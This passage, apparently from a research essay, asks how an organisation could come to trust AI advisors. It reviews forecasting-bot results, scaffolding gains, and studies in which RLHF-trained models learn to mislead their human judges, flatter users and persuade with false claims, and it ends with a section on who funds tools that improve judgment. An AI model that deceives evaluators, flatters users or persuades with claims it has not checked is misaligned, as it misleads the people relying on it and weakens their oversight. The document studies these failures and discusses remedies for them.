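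Still, AI progress is a good subject for forecasters to improve on, because benchmark scores and release dates supply many questions that resolve within months. Metaculus already includes AI among its topics. It could score the bots and the Pros separately on those questions, which would show within a year or two whether either group had stopped underestimating AI progress.

Until then, the board could shift the forecasts it receives towards faster progress. But not every forecast about AI has been too low. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering but were too hopeful about the papers the agents would write. The correction therefore makes more sense for benchmark scores than for work that takes judgment. If the board applied the correction and progress then slowed, it would have started testing its advisors a few months earlier than necessary.

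## Comparisons of better models with better use of models

Suppose the board starts testing its AI advisors early and finds them disappointing. It can wait for a better model or pay people to get more out of the current one through better search, scaffolding or extra training. The better choice depends on what limits the advisors now. If the limit is the underlying model, a good advisor can't arrive before AI in general is good enough, and by then the board may already have to make its decision because of those same models. If the limit is the effort people put into using the model, work done now could bring *A* forward.

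Forethought argued in April 2026 that the main obstacle to tools for better judgment was that few people had put serious effort into building them. Many useful tools could probably have worked with existing models, whereas two years earlier the main obstacle had been the quality of the models. Forethought expects the obstacles to change again as AI takes over research and software development. Anyone with enough computing power could then get a strong tool built quickly, and progress would be limited by computing power, users' trust in the right tools, and ground truth.

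The article gives no measurements for this and says the limits will probably differ from tool to tool. Forecasting is the best place to check the claim, because researchers can change either the model or the setup, keep the other fixed, and compare the forecast scores.

### Search, prompts and price data

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tested 14 models on 914 forecasting questions using only a prompt. Most scored about as badly as they would have by answering 50 per cent to every question. The researchers then built a system that searches for news, summarises it, collects six forecasts and combines them. Three of the six come from a version of GPT-4 that they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on examples of reasoning that had produced better forecasts than the human crowd's. They also tested the system with parts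 removed.

| Setup | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best model with only a prompt (GPT-4) | 0.208 |
| System without search or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| System with search but no fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

The full system closed about half of the gap between the best plain model and the crowd. Roughly two thirds of that gain came from search, and better prompts added almost nothing. Once the system had search and fine-tuning, the choice of model mattered little. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, scored 0.183, about the same as GPT-4 with search alone.

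Much of the gain came from newer information, so this is weaker evidence for better use of models than it looks. A news search supplies facts from after the model's training ended, and someone who hasn't seen a newspaper for months will forecast badly however good her judgment is. Developers can make this gain only once, and most AI advisors can already search the web.

Market prices have an even larger effect. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) compared models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without the market's price. Hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of the leading companies' models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any improvement the researchers got from training. The board can't count on this help, because nobody runs a market on whether it should hand over its research.

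### The same setup on successive models

Metaculus has come close to running the opposite experiment. Since 2024 it has entered simple bots in its tournaments, using different models but keeping the prompt nearly the same each season. Each bot typically searches for news, makes five forecasts and combines them.

For the first year, the model mattered most. The simple bot running on GPT-4o came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth, and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025, when the one running on OpenAI's newer o1 won. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the results for Metaculus, concluded that scaffolding gave only marginal gains. However, most other entrants had avoided o1 because of its cost, so the tournament didn't test how much good scaffolding would have added to it.

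By autumn 2025 nearly all bot makers used a leading model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that scaffolding then made a much larger difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the top five bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question on the peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding was worth roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress, and Metaculus estimates about nine months.

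A typical team should expect less, because Metaculus picked the five bots after the tournament, and top finishers tend to be lucky as well as good. Metaculus also found that better prompts couldn't raise a weaker model to the level of a leading one, so the nine months apply only to teams that have the best models.

The next season's results are harder to interpret. The best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The last two ranks are both just outside the top tenth, so the best simple bot did about as well relative to the field in spring as in autumn. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that the best simple bot in spring 2026 ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4. Their lead over the simple bot may therefore have come partly from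 the newer model.

The same tournament allowed a cleaner comparison, because Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher level of reasoning effort, which lets a model work on a question for longer. All eight did better at the higher level. GPT-5.1 gained nearly seven points, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained two to three. At 0.9 points a month, those gains equal two to eight months of model progress, and they require more computing power but no new engineering. This fits Forethought's expectation that computing power will become more important, although the most successful bots of autumn 2025 still cost only about $1.40 a question.

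Combining several bots also helped. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored about 4.5 points below the professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

Nobody yet knows which parts of a scaffold produce the gains. Among the prize winners of autumn 2025, bots that capped extreme forecasts or carefully calculated base rates tended to score higher. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers the following spring, found both correlations close to zero across all the bots surveyed. None of the 33 features it examined correlated significantly with score after correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation (0.42). The correlation with hours of development was 0.32, up from 0.08 in the autumn.

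This fits poorly with Forethought's claim that development effort is the main limit. If it were, teams that put in more effort should win fairly reliably, but Jeffrey Liang's Cup-winning bot took under 150 hours to build. Hundreds of people have already built forecasting bots, so the claim may still hold for tools that hardly anyone has tried to build, where the first 150 hours of work could achieve a great deal.

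### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast, using *reinforcement learning*. The model forecasts events whose outcomes the developers already know, receives a reward based on its accuracy, and becomes more likely to reason in ways that earned high rewards.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a fairly small model. Its score on 1,265 Polymarket questions improved from about 0.215 to 0.199, roughly level with OpenAI's much larger o1. But the market scored 0.151, so training closed only a quarter of the gap. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that such training usually improves the Brier score by 5 to 10 per cent, and warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. This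 would be a serious fault in the board's advisor, which has to distinguish a 3 per cent risk of disaster from no risk.

An experiment by the startup Mantic helps separate the effect of training from that of scaffolding. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. A score of 100 means perfect foresight, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0. With Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never matched the untrained model that had them. So the research and tools helped more than the training did, and they also made the training more effective. These results deserve some caution because they are the company's own and come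 from past questions.

Afifi and colleagues let a small open model do its own searches during training. It then scored 0.254 (lower is better) on 265 questions without market prices, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. With so few questions, that difference is too small to show which model is better, although the paper presents it as a win over the leading models. Both models also did slightly worse than answering 50 per cent to every question, which would have scored 0.25. Training did make the small model search less, answer nearly every question instead of 79 per cent of them, and give better-calibrated forecasts.

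Some of these gains may be available without training. Metaculus found that using a simple formula to correct a bot's habitual over- or underconfidence improved Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, the same amount that Turtel and colleagues gained from reinforcement learning. The questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for direct comparisons in which both methods get the same model, data and computing power.

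There may be no general answer to how much each improvement helps. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests an agent that updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it searches. An earlier version of the paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that all three main components of the agent helped, but their relative importance depended on the underlying model. A team that has measured how much its scaffold helps one model therefore has to measure it again for the next.

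### One model, two scores

The setup made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that runs a model through a test, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. Someone who saw only the first score would have thought that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond the model.

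This is a good example of a setup failing to elicit an ability, but it is weak evidence about advice. In a puzzle game, success is clearly defined and the player can try a move and see what happens, so keeping better track of earlier moves can be enough to find the solution. But the board's advisor could keep track of every relevant document and still weigh them badly. Kirgis and colleagues studied open-ended research, and when they repeated one of their studies with a different model and different agent software, most of the faults reappeared.

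Better management of long sessions would also help AI systems that do AI research, perhaps more than it would help advisors, so it could bring *D* forward along with *A*. A scaffold that collects base rates for political forecasts is less impressive but much less likely to speed up the work that forces the decision.

### The bitter lesson

One objection to this kind of work is that the next model will make it obsolete. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to help for a while, but that general methods that use more computing power eventually do better. In his 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden expected much of the work that improves AI advisors in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years, partly for Sutton's reason and partly because AI companies would spend far more on the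 same problems.

He therefore prefers projects that become more useful as computing power grows, such as his idea of training models on forecasting questions that AI writes and resolves. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports some success with a similar method. After reinforcement learning on questions generated from daily news, an 8-billion-parameter model matched gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger, at forecasting.

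The early Metaculus tournaments support the objection, since simple bots on new models beat elaborate bots on older ones. But people can move a scaffold to a new model, and Metaculus thinks models have become better at using scaffolds since autumn 2025. Finnveden also sees some value in short-lived improvements, because the people who make them learn to improve later models faster.

A gain of a few months can also be enough if it comes at the right time. Suppose new models appear on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, and a scaffold makes each one as good an advisor as the next model would be without the scaffold. The board needs an advisor as good as the plain September model, and will need six months to test it and learn to rely on it.

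| | Plain model | Model with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A good enough advisor exists | 1 September | 1 May |
| The board can rely on it | 1 March | 1 November |
| Decision on 1 October | Too late | Too late |
| Decision on 1 January | Too late | In time |
| Decision on 1 June | In time | In time |

The scaffold makes a difference only if the decision falls in the four months between 1 November and 1 March. If the decision is equally likely to come at any time in the two years from May, there is a one in six chance of this. The scaffold may be well worth paying for even so, because it costs little compared with a new model.

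The bitter lesson doesn't undo this gain. Even if the scaffold adds nothing to the September model, the board will already have spent four months testing the May model with the scaffold, and it can keep using that system. The gain would disappear if the board had to restart its tests with the new model, or if newer AI systems were so much harder to assess that the May system's advice was no longer good enough.

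The gain also depends on how long the scaffold takes to build. If engineers need three months to adapt it to the May model, the advisor is ready in August, only one month before the plain September model. If they need more than four months, they would do better to wait. A scaffold that engineers can quickly move to a new model is therefore worth more than an elaborate one that compensates for a particular model's weaknesses.

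The engineers also need to check that the scaffold still helps after each move. They may be able to test its forecasts with a few weeks of new questions, but they have no similar way to score advice on how much risk the board should accept.

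## Experiments on judging advice that has no answer key

When nobody can score a piece of advice, people usually judge it by whether it seems good. A board could read two memos on how much risk to accept and keep the advisor whose memo seems better. AI developers train models in much the same way, but they make many thousands of these comparisons, and the model learns from each one.

### How training rewards what pleases

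Developers train most chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They show people several answers to the same question and record which ones people prefer. Since asking a person about every answer would cost too much, they train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

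Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that this procedure can conflate. The true reward measures what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is how a person with limited time rates the answer. The training reward is the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training optimizes only the training reward, which inherits the weaknesses of the human reward. If people tend to approve of long, confident or flattering answers, the reward model will score such answers highly.

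The three can rise together for a while, because being right is often the easiest way to look right. They stop rising together when the model gets questions where making a wrong answer convincing is easier than finding the right one. Suppose raters give 6 out of 10 to a memo with an honest statement that the board's risk can't be estimated well, and 8 to a memo with a tidy but baseless figure. Training will favour the memo with the baseless figure, although nobody intended that.

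This is how a tool can become epistemically misaligned, steering its users away from the truth in ways they can't detect. Forethought points out that this can happen if the tool is just very good at something slightly different from finding the truth, even if it has no desire for power or anything else. The problem is worst in conceptual research, because a new distinction can be satisfying without clarifying anything, and people are bad at telling the difference on the spot.

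Developers can replace the human judge with an AI judge, which is cheaper and may notice more. But the AI judge also has to be checked, and if another AI checks it, that AI needs checking too. Forethought asks how developers could make sure that small errors in the first system shrink as this process continues. For example, a judge might give reassuring memos 2 points too many out of 100 and help train its successor. If each new judge has half the bias of the last, the bias almost vanishes after five generations, but if each has one and a half times as much, it grows to about 15 points. Without an answer key, developers can't easily tell whether the bias is shrinking or growing.

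### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested this on questions that had known answers, which they hid from the judges. One task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a short program. They trained small language models with RLHF, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge answers to 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

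Training raised people's approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. People also accepted wrong answers more often. On the story questions, the rate rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests the students wrote.

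The experiment has serious problems, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward only what sounded plausible. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, partly by switching to a newer model that could process whole stories, and training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

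Their criticism makes the study weaker evidence about chatbots in general but, in one way, more relevant to the board. The model learned to persuade when neither it nor its judge had the information that would settle the question, and giving both of them the full story fixed that. No one can supply that information for a question about what AI successors will do in three years. Even without the full story, though, the result wasn't inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues cut the story again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

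*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 per cent of a model's answers, an increase of 48 per cent. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Flattery and its effects

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

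Milder flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had ruled against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

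Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering AI were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and trusted it more. A developer choosing between the two by those ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to see the other side.

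A larger experiment suggests that people would not be better off without AI advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

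The ordinary chatbot flattered people, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning, and the choices of the two sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

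These two experiments are more compatible than they seem because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with frank AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI. An advisor can give people enough useful information to leave them better off than no advisor would, but still help them less than a franker one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found this pattern, with the more sycophantic chatbot making choices converge less.

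The results are less reassuring for questions without an answer key. On those tasks, the chatbot raised people's confidence that they had chosen well by 0.12 standard deviations, but nobody could check whether they had. Confidence rose about as much on tasks with right answers (0.14), where better accuracy partly justified the increase. A board member who felt surer after talking to an advisor therefore couldn't tell from that feeling which kind of task it was.

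An advisor can also inflate confidence without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this by imagining a perfectly rational person who asks an AI about a theory and gets examples chosen to fit it. Suppose this person gives theory A a 60 per cent chance and theory B 40 per cent, and chooses which to ask about with those same odds. A certain kind of example turns up 80 per cent of the time if A is true and 20 per cent if B is. Seeing one raises the person's belief in A to 86 per cent, and seeing the other kind lowers it to 27 per cent. Individuals become more confident, but the average belief in A across many such people stays at exactly 60 per cent whichever theory is true, because the examples depend only on what each person asked.

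Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. People saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, an AI running on GPT-5.1 showed them another set. Someone who guessed "rising by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits the real rule but doesn't expose the mistake. When the AI instead showed random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. With the model's default behaviour, only 5.9 per cent did, and their confidence rose about as much as when the AI was told to be sycophantic. Around 16 per cent of the random group dropped out, the most of any group, but even if all the dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

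The puzzle takes five minutes and is designed so that people who look only for confirmation do badly. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could add facts and arguments that people hadn't considered, which probably explains much of the difference. The board's situation would be somewhere between the two. It would get new information from its advisor, but if it asked for precedents for a safe handover, it might get a list of real ones that left out the failures.

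People don't seem to want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, likewise found that making a model more flattering than it already was did not raise its ratings, but making it franker lowered them. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it stuck to a correct answer when a user kept pushing a wrong one. It was accurate 82 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60 per cent with no special instructions and 9 per cent when told to flatter heavily.

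About 400 people then each used one version, half to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week and half to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the one with no special instructions. It didn't change their opinions more often or lead to better emails, but it did make people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions, which may be an improvement on questions this contested. A rating taken at the end of the conversation would count against an advisor that lowered the board's confidence in this way.

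### Persuasion

Flattering advice works by agreeing with people, but AI is also good at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

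| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Most of them then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost to it. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers experienced in raising money for the charity.

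The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and 12 in a slowed one. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

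People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05). False claims did as much as true ones to make people feel they had learned a lot.

If true and false advice are about equally convincing, finding advice convincing is little evidence that it is true. Suppose half of the memos that reach the board are sound. If the board finds 80 per cent of sound memos convincing and 40 per cent of unsound ones, a convincing memo has a 67 per cent chance of being sound. If a more persuasive advisor raises those figures to 95 and 85 per cent, a convincing memo has only a 53 per cent chance of being sound.

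The experiment doesn't show that every kind of advice is this bad. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade, whereas a decent advisor would have different instructions, and most policy proposals aren't simply true or false. In his 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden mentions an earlier test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. He wants developers to measure this advantage for true claims and increase it. Until an advisor has passed such a test, the board shouldn't rely much on its own conviction as a check on the advice.

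### Partial remedies

**Consistency checks** can prove that an advisor has made a mistake even when no one knows the right answer. Suppose the board asks its advisor four questions in separate sessions, each assuming that the company hands over its research in June.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be a serious incident within a year? | 10% |
| Will the main rival hand over its research too? | 60% |
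| If the rival does, will there be an incident? | 20% |
| If the rival doesn't, will there be an incident? | 5% |

The last three answers imply an overall risk of 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, but the advisor said 10 per cent. The board therefore knows, before anything has happened, that at least one of the four figures is wrong, but not which one. The advisor could make the figures consistent by raising the first to 14 per cent or cutting the third to about 13. It could also have passed the check by answering 1 per cent to every question about incidents, which might be a disastrous error. So the check is much better at catching careless or improvised advice than errors that are consistent with one another.

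Similar checks work on moral advice. Naveed and Fain used pairs of stories that describe one quarrel from each side, to see whether a model tells both people that they aren't to blame. Sometimes neither person is to blame, but a model that constantly gives this answer is tailoring it to the user instead of judging the quarrel. Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators publish how often AI systems give contradictory answers to different audiences, and whether their answers become evasive when a question involves their maker's interests.

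Some people want to build consistency into the models themselves. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay about AI output that looks right but isn't, argues that developers should aim for AI that applies its knowledge in every context, recognises the limits of that knowledge and puts valid reasoning ahead of reaching a desired conclusion. It suggests borrowing from *logical induction*, a mathematical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to claims that haven't yet been proved. A commenter objected that if AI can't solve the alignment problem in time, it hardly matters whether it produces convincing nonsense or admits that it doesn't know, because somebody will build superintelligence anyway. The author replied that the admission is much better, but agreed that it helps only if AI companies care whether their own systems think it is safe to proceed.

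In **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on questions about stories and stated the result in their title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges hadn't read the whole story but, as Chandna and colleagues note, had other information to judge the arguments by. Debate can therefore expose an error that one side notices and the judge can confirm. It won't expose an error that both sides share, which is a real danger if they are copies of one model, and it is weaker when there is no text to check a claim against.

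The persuasion experiments suggest an easy improvement. If AI persuades by making many claims, the board could limit each side to a dozen and take a day to check them. This would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found, though they measured how much people's views changed, not whether those views became more accurate.

**Training on checkable questions** removes the need for a human judge, but only where answers are available. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong, although this result comes from the same flawed set-up. Developers also need to know whether honest habits carry over to questions without answers. They can partly test this by training a model in one checkable field, such as forecasting, and examining it in another that it hasn't trained on. Failure would be a strong warning, but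 success would still leave doubt about whether the habits carry over to questions without answers. The same doubt applies to Shulman's plan to carry rules of reasoning over from factual questions to moral ones. Researchers on *weak-to-strong generalisation* study the related problem of whether a strong model trained by a weaker judge learns what the judge intended or copies its mistakes.

Experimenters can test judges by giving them deliberately misleading advisors, like those in Finnveden's forecasting laboratory. Finnveden also proposes a version without a deceiver, in which people discuss a subject with an AI and then answer questions on related matters, to see whether they do better or worse than before.

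Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an advisor that misleads as a result of its training may not resemble one that misleads on instruction. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity. It had detected bad code almost perfectly when researchers had trained a model to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

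**Delayed scoring** means waiting to judge advice until more of its consequences are visible. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* gives a firsthand account of a developer trying an AI tool that builds whole applications. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, then grew steadily less excited over the next few hours. A rating after ten minutes would have been glowing. As AI tools become able to impress people for days or weeks, scoring has to be delayed longer to catch the same fault.

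Waiting also lets persuasion wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when they followed up five to ten months later. A board that waited a few months before acting on a memo would be much less swayed by its rhetoric, but might also retain less of its information. The wait would also use up months of the window. Delayed scoring therefore suits the preparation that institutions can do before *A*, when they have time to find out which advisors' memos still look good a year later.

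### Familiar and unfamiliar philosophy

Suppose an advisor passes all of these tests, and philosophers agree that it handles familiar moral problems as well as the best philosophers do. The board then asks it a new kind of question, such as whether the company may make a thousand copies of a digital mind and delete them at the end of the day. People disagree about whether the board should trust the answer.

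The case for trusting AI advice that has no answer key is the same as the case for handing philosophical questions to AI, which came up in MacAskill's discussion with Dai. One reason given there is that the conclusions human philosophers would reach aren't special, so an AI that reaches different ones hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Another is that people are more likely than AI to make random errors.

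It is hard to know whether the advisor learned from the familiar problems how to find good arguments or which arguments philosophers admire. Either kind of advisor would earn the same marks on problems that philosophers have discussed for decades, because the literature contains the objections they respect. The two kinds could perform differently on the question about copies, where there is much less literature to imitate. But if human conclusions aren't special, the board can't use them to find out which kind of advisor it has.

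Human philosophers also learn partly by pleasing teachers and reviewers, as defenders can point out, so the board should be modest about human answers too. But training puts far more pressure on a model to please its judges than a career puts on a philosopher, and small differences between pleasing judges and being right matter more as that pressure grows.

The point about random errors is also weaker than it looks, because random errors tend to cancel out when judgments are combined. An AI that is more accurate than each philosopher may therefore be less accurate than their majority vote. If nine philosophers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 73 per cent of the time. Nine copies of an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, and always makes the same mistakes, will still be right only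 70 per cent of the time. Real philosophers share teachers, books and prejudices, so their majority would be right less than 73 per cent of the time.

Some people think that what is right for a person depends on what that person would want after ideal reflection. If so, an advisor can't miss a moral truth that lies beyond everyone's reflection, but it can still influence what people conclude when it helps them reflect. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one short conversation with a flattering AI made people surer that they had been in the right. The board might therefore accept the copies after reflecting with one advisor but refuse them after reflecting with another.

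People who want a long pause, as Dai does, but don't expect one may still favour making AI better at philosophy, because otherwise people would face the new questions with worse help.

If the board asks its advisor whether it may delete the copies, it has to take much of the answer on trust. If it asks for the best objections to its plan, it can examine each objection, put it to people who disagree with one another, and change the plan if the objection holds up. The board could still accept a bad objection, and the advisor could leave out the one that matters. But accepting a bad objection would usually do less harm, because the company would lose some time or money, while acting on a mistaken permission could destroy the copies.

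## Who pays for tools that improve judgment

An advisor that finds the strongest objections to a plan may be worth far more to the rest of the world than to the customer who pays for it. If the advisor persuades the board to postpone a dangerous handover, everyone becomes safer, but the company pays for the advice and loses time. Economists call such effects on people outside a sale *externalities*, and markets usually supply too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to outsiders.

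### Why the market would be slow

The market may still supply the advisor eventually. Suppose an advisor on handing over AI research would cost $8 million to build now and be worth $1 billion to the world, but only $1 million to the companies that might buy it. Nobody would build it now. If better general models halved the cost every year, building it would start to pay after three years, so *A* would come three years later than it could have. Faster AI progress would cut the cost sooner, but it would also bring *D* forward.

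Buyers' difficulty in judging quality also delays these tools. Suppose a good advisor is worth $100,000 a year to a company and costs $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worthless and costs almost nothing. If half the advisors on sale are good and buyers can't tell which, they should pay at most $50,000, and the makers of good advisors lose money on every sale. A track record would solve this, but somebody has to pay for the advisor until it has one. An advisor that makes short-range forecasts can build a record in months. Scenario planning takes much longer because, as Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) points out, nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030.

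Customers may also prefer an advisor that agrees with them, as people did in some of the experiments on flattery. They have little reason to switch until bad advice causes a loss they notice. A trader may notice within days, but a board might take years and could blame the outcome on something else.

Forethought expects the main buyers of strategic tools to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools take time to use well and may need a lot of computing power. Someone in the organisation has to risk their own reputation on the purchase, although most of the benefit goes to others. Some tools may also have to be quite good before many people want them, which would leave their makers short of income while improving them.

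Forethought guessed in 2025 that extra effort might bring forward the most obviously lucrative applications by only weeks or months, but others by many months or even years. Delays of that size matter if the window lasts 9 to 21 months, as in the earlier example with three doublings of the time horizon. Qureshi's 80,000 Hours article *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s. The example overstates the delay, since nobody could design a vaccine against a virus that hadn't appeared yet, but more practice with mRNA vaccines beforehand might have saved some time.

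### Where the money goes

If this argument is right, private money should go first to forecasts for trading. A fund keeps the profit from a better forecast, can soon check the forecast against prices, and loses money if it trades on forecasts made to please it. Insurers have similar reasons to pay for accurate forecasts of the risks they cover. Qureshi also expects trading to attract forecasting tools by default, and sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to reason well about ethics.

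Recent investments fit this pattern. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reports that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising money in April to help businesses forecast political and market events. Its co-founders said they were raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. Investors are also backing prediction markets. Pascal, a new rival to Kalshi and Polymarket, announced a $9 million round in July, according to Fortune (2026).

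Philanthropic funding for AI that helps people reason is smaller. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving invited projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning until February 2026 in its *Request for Proposals*. It planned to spend about $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Sooth's funding round alone would be at least five times that budget. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks of work in 2025. For comparison, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes a pooled fund for AI in the public interest generally. All these figures come from the funders.

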